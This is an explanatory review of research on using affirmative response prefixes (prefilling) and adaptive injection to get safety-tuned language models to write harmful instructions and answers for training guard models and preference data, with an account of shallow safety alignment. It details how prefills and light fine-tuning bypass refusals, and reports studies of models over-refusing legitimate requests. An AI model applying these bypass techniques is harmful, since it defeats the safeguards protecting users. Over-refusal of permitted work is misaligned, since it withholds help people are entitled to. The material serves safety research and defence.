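# Using affirmative prefixes to make safety-tuned language models write harmful training data, and the limits of the method

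## Why safety researchers need harmful text and why models refuse to write it

A large language model is a program that writes by continuing the text it receives. Companies that offer such models to the public first train them on large amounts of text from web pages and books, then train them further to refuse requests for things like malware or harassment. A model with this further training is called safety-tuned, and its refusal rate is the share of requests it refuses. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a safety-tuned model to produce what it was trained to refuse.

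So developers add more defences, which have to learn from examples of the text they are supposed to stop. Safety researchers therefore routinely need harmful text. A language model could write a lot of it cheaply, but the models that write best mostly refuse. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) got round this by starting the model's reply with a few words of agreement and letting the model continue.

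### What the harmful text is for

Researchers use much of this harmful text to train guard models. A guard model is a classifier, often itself a language model, that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. It runs alongside the chat model and blocks what it flags. The guard that Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built in *WildGuard* cut the success rate of jailbreaks in their test from 79.8% to 2.4%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses one classifier for what users type and another for what the model writes, both trained on synthetic text. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each answer together with the conversation around it, to catch attacks that disguise the harmful part.

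All of these need examples, sometimes a great many. For *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team at Alibaba (2025) used more than 1.19 million. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that as chat models become safer, harmful outputs turn up naturally less often, which leaves less data for training the next detector.

Distillation makes the shortage worse. It means training a small student model to reproduce the judgements of a larger teacher model, and the reason to do it is cost: a guard with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) is too big to run on a phone. Lee and colleagues wanted a student of 435 million. For each request and answer, their training minimises

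$$(1-\lambda)\cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{BCE}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probability of harm, $q$, departs from the teacher's, $p$, while BCE is the ordinary penalty for missing the recorded label, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Labels are cheap in this arrangement, because the teacher can supply as many as anyone wants. What runs out is varied harmful text to label, and without variety the student fits its training set and misses new kinds of request.

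The chat model's own safety training also uses harmful text, in the form of preference pairs. A preference pair is a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request. For a harmful request the preferred answer is usually a refusal and the rejected answer is the harmful text itself. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, set out the most common recipe, direct preference optimisation, whose loss for one pair is

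$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(a) - r(b)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{p_{\mathrm{train}}(y)}{p_{\mathrm{fixed}}(y)}$$

Here $a$ is the preferred answer and $b$ is the rejected one. For each answer, $r$ compares the probability that the model in training gives it in reply to the request with the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training pushes the model toward $a$ and away from $b$. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Without $b$, the loss has no second term, so training has no harmful answer to push the model away from.

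The preferred half of each pair, the refusal, is easy to get. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared human-written refusals with ones it induced the model to write, and adopted the model's own. *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) argues that the rejected half is the bottleneck because well-aligned models won't write it. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used jailbreaks to get some of its unsafe answers. It got the rest by putting harmful requests to models directly and using a classifier to pick out the unsafe answers.

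### Instructions and responses

"Harmful text" includes harmful instructions and harmful responses, which researchers produce and check differently. A request for a phishing email is a harmful instruction, and the phishing email itself is a harmful response. A harmful instruction can also receive a harmless response, such as a refusal. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which is programmers' jargon for stopping a program. An explanation and a refusal triggered by the word "kill" are both harmless, so a harm label alone cannot identify the needless refusal. Their guard therefore judges whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

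The Qwen Team divided its safety policy into fine categories, collected a few seed instructions for each, and had language models write similar ones. It also paired unsafe instructions with safe ones of similar wording, so that the guard would not learn to treat a harmless verb as a sign of danger. The team found that safety-tuned models "rarely generate unsafe output", so it used base models, which have been through only the first phase of training, to write unsafe responses. HarmAug uses its prefix to generate instructions and has other models write the responses.

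Responses are also harder to check. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 label their data and compared 500 of the labels with the majority view of human annotators. The two agreed on 92% of items for harm in the request and 95% for refusal, but only 82% for harm in the response. The annotators of the test set also agreed with one another least about harmful responses. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.50 for harmful responses, 0.55 for harmful requests and 0.72 for refusal. A fair amount of the apparent error in a guard model may therefore be disagreement among people about what counts as harm.

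### Scoring a guard model

Suppose 100 requests arrive and 20 of them are harmful. A guard that flags nothing is right 80% of the time and useless, which is why researchers rarely rely on plain accuracy. They use precision, the share of flagged requests that really are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful requests that the guard flags. If the guard flags 25 requests and 15 of those are harmful, precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and recall is 15/20, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

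$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, so a guard cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything.

Most guards give each request a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to block. F1 describes one threshold. Moving the threshold trades precision for recall, as in this continuation of the invented example:

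| Threshold | Requests flagged | Of these, harmful | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Middle | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Low | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it is the AUPRC. Joining the three points above with straight lines gives an area of roughly 0.8. A perfect guard would reach 1, and one that scored requests at random would get about 0.2, the share of harmful requests in the batch. Lee and colleagues report both measures, and a guard can do well on one and worse on the other.

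### How a chat model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A language model generates a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, $P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. Each token of a reply therefore depends on the tokens before it, including those the model has just produced.

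Formatting turns this procedure into a conversation. Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open model software, explains how in its guide *Chat templates*. A chat template turns the list of messages into one token sequence, in effect a single document, with control tokens marking where the user's turn and the model's turn start. When the user presses enter, the software typically adds the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue writing the user's message.

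Refusal training uses the same format. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version. The developer collects harmful requests paired with refusals and benign requests paired with proper answers, then trains the model to make both kinds of reply more probable, weighting the harmful requests by $\alpha$ and the benign ones by $1-\alpha$. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made the model substantially safer by adding only a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the total, to an ordinary training set. Developers can then train the model on preference pairs, as above.

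With too many safety examples, though, Bianchi and colleagues' models also refused safe requests that looked a little like unsafe ones. Xue and colleagues show that this happens because models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests along with the harm. They took the harmful requests from a training set, removed the harmful intent, and tested models on what was left. A model with its refusals largely removed refused 3.6% of these harmless remainders. It refused all of them after refusal training with no benign examples, and 71% when benign examples made up 80% of the training weight.

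### Refusals in the way of a dataset

A researcher building a guard model has a good reason to ask for harmful text, but that reason reaches the model only as text in the user's turn, which anyone could type. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students sent to three language models while defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive or watered-down answers as refusals. The rate was 21.8% when the user stated that the work was authorised and 11.6% when the user did not. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly for more sensitive tasks, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because removing the statement from the same requests lowered the rate to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, and defending a network is different from writing a dataset, but these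 results suggest that explaining one's purpose is a poor way to get past a refusal.

Direct requests for harmful instructions are much less successful. When Lee and colleagues asked a small safety-tuned model from Google for such instructions, using examples but no prefix, it complied about 13% of the time. The usable yield, or the share of generated items fit for the dataset after removing refusals and failures, was therefore at most about 13%.

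Refusals waste computation, but they do more harm if they end up in the training data. If they are labeled "harmful instruction", a guard model trained on them learns to treat apologies as dangerous. A refusal used as the rejected answer in a preference pair is worse, because training then makes the model less likely to refuse, which is the opposite of the aim. To prevent this, Chae and colleagues keep a pair only if a safety classifier finds the preferred answer safe and the rejected one unsafe, and NVIDIA's developers filter in a similar way.

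Correct labels do not entirely remove the problem. Builders of guard datasets often get their harmless answers from safety-tuned models, which refuse, and their harmful answers from models without safety training, which don't. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited the WildGuard data and found 10,651 refusals among the answers to harmful requests, all labelled harmless. Each label may well be right, but because refusal wording almost always appears with a harmless label, a guard can learn to rely on that wording instead of judging the content. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding a refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers, leaving the rest unchanged. For 37.7% of the harmful test answers, at least one of three such sentences flipped the WildGuard model's verdict to harmless, compared with 0.7% for three control sentences. Two guards trained on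 data with more varied safe answers, including warnings and offers of other help, flipped on about 5%, close to their control rates. This fits the explanation, but the guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Two meanings of "affirmative prefix"

Researchers use "affirmative prefix" for two techniques that are easy to confuse. In one, the user's message tells the model to begin its reply with certain agreeable words. This request-side prefix is known as prefix injection. The model still writes the whole reply, including the first token, so it can ignore the instruction and refuse.

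In the other, someone places the agreeable words in the reply itself, just after the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continues from there. This is called a response prefix, or prefill. Prefilling has many harmless uses. Hugging Face, for example, documents it as a way to make a model answer in a fixed data format. It requires control over the token sequence, or a service that lets customers write the start of a reply, whereas anyone with a chat window can try a request-side prefix. From here on, "prefix" alone means the response prefix, which is the main subject of this report.

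Lee and colleagues sampled 10,000 outputs from the same small Google model and counted how often it produced an instruction instead of a refusal. With a request-side prefix, it did so about 10% of the time, slightly less often than with no prefix. With a response prefix, it did so about 97% of the time. The two prefixes used different words, so this was not a clean test of placement, and the counts came from a simple pattern matcher. Still, wording alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 86 percentage points.

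## How the prefix is used to build a dataset

A prefix that gets past refusals lets a researcher generate harmful instructions. Training a guard model also requires an answer to each instruction and a label that records whether the pair is harmful. HarmAug (Lee et al., ICLR 2025) used four models to build these labelled pairs and trained a fifth on them, but prefilled only one of the five.

### From example instructions to labelled pairs

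The pipeline starts from the WildGuard training data. For each new instruction, the software draws a few existing ones at random and lists them as examples. It asks Gemma-1.1-2b-it, the small Google model whose refusals Lee and colleagues counted, for a new one that does not copy them. It then places a few agreeable words at the start of the reply and lets the model finish. If $z$ stands for the whole sequence of examples, request and prefix, the new instruction $\hat{x}$ is a sample from the model's distribution over continuations:

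$$\hat{x} \sim p_{\mathrm{Gemma}}(\,\cdot \mid z)$$

The request and the prefix stay the same every time, so variety comes only from the changing examples and random sampling. Lee and colleagues generated 100,000 instructions this way.

HarmAug uses the prefix only to get harmful requests from Gemma. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-tuned model from Meta, then writes a refusal to each request. The harmful answers come from a version of Meta's older Llama-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, which undid its safety training. This model needs no prefix because it no longer refuses. A team that copied the prefix but had no such model would end up with 100,000 harmful requests and only refusals to pair with them.

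The software also pairs each instruction with an empty answer, so that the guard learns to classify requests with or without a reply. This gives three items per instruction, or 300,000 in all.

The teacher, Llama-Guard-3, then labels every item. It is a guard model from Meta with eight billion parameters, and it gives each pair of instruction $\hat{x}$ and answer $\hat{y}$ a probability of being harmful. The label $c$ is

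$$c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(\text{harmful} \mid \hat{x}, \hat{y}) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \tau = 0.5$$

An item counts as harmful if the teacher gives it a probability of harm above 0.5. The label doesn't depend on which model wrote the text or what the researchers asked for. For example, Gemma wrote an instruction asking for a story about the misuse of AI that stressed the need for regulation. The teacher scored it 0.002, so a failed attempt at a harmful instruction can still serve as a harmless example.

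### What the student learns from

The student is DeBERTa-v3-large, a model of 435 million parameters that reads a whole text at once and returns a verdict instead of writing a reply. Lee and colleagues trained it on the WildGuard data and the new items together, going through the set three times. The training minimises the distillation loss given earlier, averaged over all items. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities of harm for item $i$, and $c_i$ is its recorded label, the BCE term is

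$$\mathrm{BCE}_i = -\big[c_i \log q_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-q_i)\big]$$

Lee and colleagues print this term without its minus sign, which must be a mistake, because minimising the term as printed would push the student toward wrong answers. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives equal weight to copying the teacher and matching the label.

For the new items, these two aims are the same. Lee and colleagues found that plain verdicts of 0 or 1 worked better than the teacher's graded probabilities, so they used those verdicts throughout. When $p_i$ is 1, the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ reduces to $-\log q_i$, which is also the BCE for an item labelled harmful. Each new item therefore adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the teacher's verdict. The loss is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8 and 1.61 when it is 0.2.

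The value of $\lambda$ matters only for older WildGuard items where the teacher disagrees with the recorded label. With equal weights, the loss on such an item is lowest when the student outputs 0.5. The new items are labeled only by the teacher, Llama-Guard-3, so the student learns its mistakes on them as correct.

### What the new data added

Lee and colleagues trained the student with and without the new data, tested it on four benchmarks, and averaged each result over three training runs. OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat contain only instructions, while HarmBench and the WildGuard test set pair instructions with answers.

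| Benchmark | F1 without | F1 with | AUPRC without | AUPRC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.7092 | 0.7236 | 0.7869 | 0.8791 |
| ToxicChat | 0.6118 | 0.6283 | 0.6837 | 0.7553 |
| HarmBench | 0.8379 | 0.8331 | 0.8806 | 0.8841 |
| WildGuard test set | 0.7507 | 0.7576 | 0.8337 | 0.8265 |
| Average | 0.7274 | 0.7357 | 0.7962 | 0.8362 |

The average AUPRC rose by 0.04, about seven times the standard deviation between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The average F1 rose by 0.008, roughly one standard deviation, which could well be chance with only three runs. The slight falls in F1 on HarmBench and in AUPRC on the WildGuard test set are also within the variation between runs. The new data clearly made the student better at ranking items by harmfulness, but did little to improve its decisions at the single threshold used to calculate F1. An operator who adjusted that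 threshold might benefit more from the better ranking.

Nearly all of the AUPRC gain comes from the two benchmarks that contain only instructions, where AUPRC rose by 0.092 and 0.072. This is roughly as expected, since the method's new contribution is a supply of instructions. AUPRC barely changed on the benchmarks that include answers, so the harmful answers, which required a second, deliberately damaged model to produce, made no visible difference there.

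When Lee and colleagues removed the empty answers from the new data and kept everything else, average AUPRC was 0.7631 and average F1 was 0.7100, both below the scores of the student trained without any new data. The same 100,000 instructions can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the student is also trained on them without an answer.

HarmAug's student model, a guard with 435 million parameters, has a higher average AUPRC than guards with seven or eight billion, including its own teacher (0.7720). The student already beat all of them when trained without the new data (0.7962). Much of its advantage probably comes from the WildGuard training data, since WildGuard itself, the one large guard trained on the same data, has the highest average F1 in the comparison (0.7479). WildGuard's AUPRC is unknown because its software gives verdicts without probabilities.

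Lee and colleagues also compared HarmAug with two other ways of enlarging the training set. One randomly swaps, inserts and deletes words in the existing instructions, which requires no jailbreak. It raised average AUPRC to 0.8161, half of HarmAug's gain, but F1 fell to 0.7133. The other trains a small language model to write instructions that the teacher scores as harmful. It reached an average AUPRC of 0.8050, with F1 almost unchanged. HarmAug did better than either on both measures.

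The experiment doesn't show how much the prefix itself contributed, because nobody trained a student on instructions that Gemma wrote without one. Gemma complied about 13% of the time when asked directly, so collecting 100,000 instructions that way would take around 770,000 attempts, compared with about 103,000 with the prefix. That is feasible for a model this small. Instructions collected without the prefix might be milder, since a safety-tuned model was willing to write them, but that is a guess. Students trained on instructions from other generators also scored close to the one trained on Gemma's. The results support adding machine-written harmful instructions to a guard's training data and show that the prefix makes them easy to collect, but they don't show that prefilled instructions are better than others.

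The student runs faster and uses less memory than the teacher because it is smaller, and a student trained without the new data would run just as efficiently. On the WildGuard test set, the student took 43 microseconds per token, compared with 173 for the teacher, and its memory use peaked at 3.4 gigabytes instead of 28.8. Even 3.4 gigabytes is a lot for a phone. Lee and colleagues note that current phones have 6 to 12 gigabytes and let an app use only a small part of it.

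HarmAug also tests the finished student guard on two practical jobs. The first is red-teaming, where developers search for requests that make a model misbehave. A program was trained to write such requests, with a guard scoring its attempts. Training took about 9 hours with the student as scorer, instead of 17 with the teacher. The teacher then rated the resulting requests 0.82 for harmfulness, compared with 0.99 for those produced when it had done the scoring itself. The second job is detecting an attack that hides harmful text in a numeric code. Both guards missed it at first. After further training that included 25 examples of the attack, the student detected most of it, while the teacher still detected it poorly. Neither test included a student trained without the prefilled data, so the results support small guards in general but are little evidence that this data helps.

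### Eliciting the rejected answer

In June 2025, Chae and colleagues published a method called Refusal-Aware Adaptive Injection. Unlike HarmAug, the method uses a prefilled model to write harmful answers, which serve as the rejected responses in preference pairs.

A safety-tuned model first answers a harmful request normally, and its refusal becomes the preferred answer. The software then has the model answer again and, before each token, checks how much probability the model gives to words typical of its refusals. If that probability gets too high, the software inserts an agreeable phrase at that point, and the model continues from there. The software also prevents the reply from ending too early. The result becomes the rejected answer if a safety classifier labels it harmful and the original refusal safe.

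A response prefix acts only at the start of the reply, so the model can still refuse a sentence later. Chae and colleagues found that the models they tested began to refuse at different points, occasionally more than a dozen tokens in, so they let the insertion point vary. This requires access to the model's token probabilities while it writes.

The comparison between a fixed prefix and adaptive insertion used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a safety-tuned model from Meta, with four sets of harmful requests and two automatic judges. How much adaptive insertion helps depends heavily on the judge. On one set, JailbreakBench, the language model GPT-4o rated 71% of the fixed-prefix answers and 73% of the adaptive ones as harmful. StrongREJECT, a scorer built to measure whether a jailbreak really succeeded, gave 28% and 64%. The other three sets show the same pattern, though on one of them GPT-4o's ratings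 also showed a clear improvement. The judges may differ because a fixed prefix often produces answers that sound compliant but contain little usable harmful content. Such answers would work poorly as rejected answers in the dataset, since training would push the model away from a compliant tone rather than from harmful content.

Adaptive insertion produced harmful answers about 60% of the time on each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters, averaged over four judges and the same four sets of requests. Without it, the rates were 2% for Llama, 5% for Qwen2.5 and 27% for Mistral. A builder should therefore expect to lose roughly four in ten requests before the filter checks the preferred answer. The loss is larger with a model like Mistral, because some of its ordinary answers are also harmful and cannot be used as the preferred answer.

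### Training on the elicited answers

To test whether such pairs make a model safer, Chae and colleagues took 2,000 harmful requests from a collection of conversations that Anthropic had published. For the training they used a relative of direct preference optimisation called SimPO. For a preferred answer $a$ and a rejected answer $b$ to request $x$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|a|}\log p(a \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|b|}\log p(b \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

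Here $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the answers in tokens, $p$ is the probability under the model being trained, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should outscore the other. Unlike direct preference optimisation, SimPO uses no fixed reference model.

Dividing by length is important because refusals are short and harmful answers tend to be long. Suppose a model gives each token of a 10-token refusal a probability of 0.5, and each token of a 200-token harmful answer a probability of 0.9. The total log-probabilities are about −6.9 for the refusal and −21.1 for the harmful answer, so the refusal is more likely as a whole. Per token, they are −0.69 and −0.11, so the harmful answer's tokens are much more likely on average. A loss that compared the totals would be low for this pair, as if the model had nearly learned to prefer the refusal.

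Chae and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Alpaca, an early open chat model. They left out Llama and Qwen, which were already so well aligned that further training could have shown little benefit. For comparison, they also built training data with three other attacks. GPTFuzzer wraps the request in automatically generated jailbreak templates. Emulated disalignment uses a safety-tuned model together with a version without safety training. Refusal ablation suppresses refusal inside the model, but its published code did not support Mistral. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, according to StrongREJECT.

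| Source of the rejected answers | Alpaca | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37.14% | 35.35% |
| GPTFuzzer | 31.35% | 18.74% |
| Emulated disalignment | 10.50% | 41.20% |
| Refusal ablation | 12.24% | not tested |
| Adaptive injection | 7.63% | 16.88% |

Each average covers four test sets. (Three of the printed averages, for untrained Alpaca and for both models after emulated disalignment, are half a point lower than the separate rates imply. Nothing turns on the difference.)

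Adaptive injection did best on both models, but its lead over GPTFuzzer on Mistral is under two points, and Chae and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs. On 217 held-out requests from the Anthropic collection, Alpaca's harmful answers fell from about 10% to 0.46%, or one answer. Mistral's fell only from 36 to 24 on those requests, but its harmful rate fell by roughly half or more on the three test sets from other sources. So the models did not just learn to recognise the kind of request they were trained on.

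Data from emulated disalignment made Alpaca much safer but made Mistral more harmful on all four test sets. A developer who checked only Alpaca would have missed this. Chae and colleagues do not explain the result, but they note that emulated disalignment tends to produce truncated and ungrammatical text. It also obtained harmful answers from Mistral only slightly more often than plain requests did. If many of the rejected answers were truncated or ungrammatical, Mistral may have learned to avoid those flaws and write its harmful answers fluently, though that would not explain why Alpaca improved.

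General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Alpaca's score went from 41.0% to 41.1% and Mistral's from 59.0% to 58.9%. Scores on tests of school science and everyday physical reasoning changed by at most 0.2 points.

However, none of these tests contains harmless requests that look dangerous, and all 2,000 training requests were harmful. Xue and colleagues showed, with a different training method, that training only on harmful requests can make a model refuse harmless ones too. A multiple-choice exam would not reveal this. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes preference data that address the problem. NVIDIA used harmless requests designed to make the model refuse, and marked a proper answer as preferred and a needless refusal as rejected. It also drew candidate answers from five open models so that the data would not all be in one model's style.

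It is also unclear how well the method works on larger models. The largest model Chae and colleagues tested had eight billion parameters, and they suggest trying models of 70 billion or more next. They used only one preference method and one graphics card. More important for anyone who wants to use the technique, both models they made safer initially answered more than a third of harmful requests, so it is unknown whether elicited answers would also help a model that already refuses almost all of them.

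### Later datasets

The clearest adoption of HarmAug's prefix is in *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a guard dataset for finance, medicine and law. *ExpGuard* points out that ordinary guards miss harmful requests written in professional jargon. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk. A guard that doesn't know the term won't recognize that a request for ways to hide a haircut is a request for help with misleading people.

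Choi and colleagues collected about 766,000 candidate terms from Wikipedia and cut them to 2,646 through automatic filtering and a human vote. For each term, they gave GPT-4o the opening of the Wikipedia article and asked for harmful instructions involving the term. GPT-4o usually refuses such requests, so they added HarmAug's affirmative prefix, a step they call "essential". However, they describe putting the prefix before their instructions to the model. Read literally, this places it in the request, where a prefix had no effect on Lee and colleagues' Gemma model. They give no refusal rates in describing the step, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-4o behaves differently from Gemma, whether the rest of the prompt got it to comply, or whether the description is imprecise.

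Like HarmAug, Choi and colleagues used separate models to write the harmful answers and the refusals. The harmful answers came from an early version of Mistral-7B, which they chose because older models comply more readily, and the refusals came from a newer Google model. Three language models from different companies then labelled each item with one of 13 categories of harm or as harmless, and an item stayed in the dataset only if at least two chose the same category. This removed 4.8% of the items generated for the three fields. The finished dataset has 58,928 labelled prompts, including general material from earlier collections. Choi and colleagues planned to require people to agree to terms of use before downloading the sensitive parts.

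The guard trained on these data has seven billion parameters. On a test set of professional requests, it had an F1 score of 93.3% for instructions and 92.7% for answers, compared with 84.4% and 77.4% for WildGuard. When Choi and colleagues retrained the guard without the finance, medical and legal data, its score fell to 85.3% for instructions but only to 92.0% for answers. The specialised data therefore account for most of the lead on instructions but almost none of the larger lead on answers. HarmAug's benchmarks also show that harmful instructions made this way help a guard to judge instructions.

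Not all of the eight-point difference is due to the harmful instructions, because the specialised data also include harmless ones. The test set also covers the same fields as the training data and shares their labelling procedure, so the guard may have learned features peculiar to these data. On older public benchmarks, which have neither similarity to the training data, removing the specialised material lowered the score by 0.6 points for both instructions and answers.

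A prefix can also help with base models, the source of the unsafe answers in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. These models have no refusals to overcome, but they don't reliably answer questions either. For a test set described in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), the researchers rewrote each harmful request as the opening of a text and had a 72-billion-parameter base model continue it. They used the results to check whether other models recognise unsafe answers.

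*HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for the automatic judges that decide whether an answer is harmful, also uses affirmative openings as test cases. It pairs each harmful request with four harmful answers, two written by models without safety training and two obtained by jailbreaking safety-tuned models. The benchmark also includes answers that a judge should label harmless. To make some of these, the researchers told a model to start its reply with words of agreement, then kept only the first sentence, which promises help but gives none. A judge that labels such an answer harmful is reacting to the agreement alone, and would keep empty answers if it were used to filter a set of prefilled ones.

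*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) uses prefilled text for the opposite purpose, to make a model safer. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers. For half of the safety-related requests in training, the researchers prefilled the first 500 words of this reasoning with a bad example. For harmful requests, the example came from a weakly safety-tuned model that tended to go along with the harm, and for harmless ones, from a model deliberately made too cautious. Training adjusts only what the model writes after the prefilled words, so the model learns to reach a good answer from a bad start.

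## Why a few words of agreement can prevent a refusal

Each token of a reply depends on the tokens before it, so for a request $x$ and a reply of $n$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, the probability of the whole reply is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens of the reply before position $t$. The formula is the same whether the model chose those tokens or, as with a response prefix, someone else typed them.

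In an invented, harmless example, a bookshop trains its assistant never to reveal how a novel ends, and a customer asks for the ending of a mystery. The table gives made-up probabilities for what the assistant does next.

| Words already in the reply | Declines | Gives the ending | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "Certainly." | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "Certainly. In the last chapter," | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

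The request and the assistant are the same in every row. The bookshop would probably never notice the behavior in the lower two rows, because an assistant that chooses its own opening rarely starts with "Certainly." If it did so once in 100 replies and gave away the ending each time, it would still refuse about 98% of requests. A refusal rate measured in ordinary use averages over the openings the model tends to choose, so it can show very little about what happens after the openings it avoids.

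Real safety-tuned models behave much like this assistant. Researchers have offered several explanations of why their training leaves them that way.

### Competing aims and missing examples

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that a jailbreak can set these aims against one another. Wei and colleagues studied requests that tell the model to begin its answer with agreeable words. They argue that the model complies because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions, and that it then carries on because a refusal rarely follows such words in the text it learned from. Methods like HarmAug use a response prefix, which puts the words in the model's answer directly, so only the second part of the explanation applies to them.

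Wei and colleagues tried this on 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 answered seven (22%) when told to begin with agreeable words, two (6%) when told to begin with a plain greeting, and one (3%) when asked directly. This suggests that agreeable words help prevent refusals, but the evidence rests on very few cases. Claude v1.3 answered none in any condition, which might mean that it ignored the instruction about its opening or that it followed the instruction and refused anyway. Wei and colleagues doubted that making models bigger would fix the problem, because safety training can include a penalty for drifting far from the pretrained model, which tends to continue a response in the way it began.

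Lee and colleagues suggested a simpler reason in HarmAug but did not test it. People seldom agree to do something and then immediately refuse, so the human-written replies that a model first learns from contain almost no examples of this. The later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, doesn't make up for the lack. In it, the model writes replies and a reward strengthens the good ones, but the reward rarely penalises what follows an agreement.

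Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had already explained this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The reward applies to replies the model writes itself. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it writes hardly any replies that open with agreement, so training has almost none to penalise. The bookshop's assistant would open with agreement in one reply in 100.

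This is closer to a second weakness that Wei and colleagues described, mismatched generalisation, in which pretraining covers many situations that safety training does not. Their examples were mostly requests in unusual encodings or formats, but a reply that already begins with agreement also fits the description.

### How Qi and colleagues measured shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues call safety training "shallow safety alignment" when it changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its reply. They tested for it with 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmful.

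Refusals were very uniform. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock phrases for 96.1% of the instructions, and a seven-billion-parameter Gemma chat model from Google began with a single phrase for 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then started the replies of the base Llama and Gemma models with a refusal, the reverse of what HarmAug does. Llama's share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A developer could therefore make a model look mostly safe by teaching it only how to begin its replies.

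That shows the shortcut exists, not that real training takes it. To find out, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo write harmful answers to the same instructions. At each position $k$ they gave the safety-tuned model and its base version the same request and the same first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, and measured how far apart their predictions for the next token were:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

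The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next, and it is zero if the two models agree exactly. In the bookshop example, shallow training greatly changes the assistant's first words but barely changes what comes after them. Before training, the assistant might have declined with probability 0.10, revealed the ending with 0.80 and done something else with 0.10. The divergence between these probabilities and the first row of the table is about 2.17. After "Certainly. In the last chapter," the untrained assistant might have had probabilities of 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02, and the divergence between these and the last row is about 0.01.

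In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. As a result, the safety-tuned models' attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as Qi and colleagues put more tokens of the harmful answer at the start of the reply.

When they undid the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the probabilities of the first tokens again changed the most. This may be why so little training was enough to produce the Llama-2 that wrote HarmAug's harmful answers.

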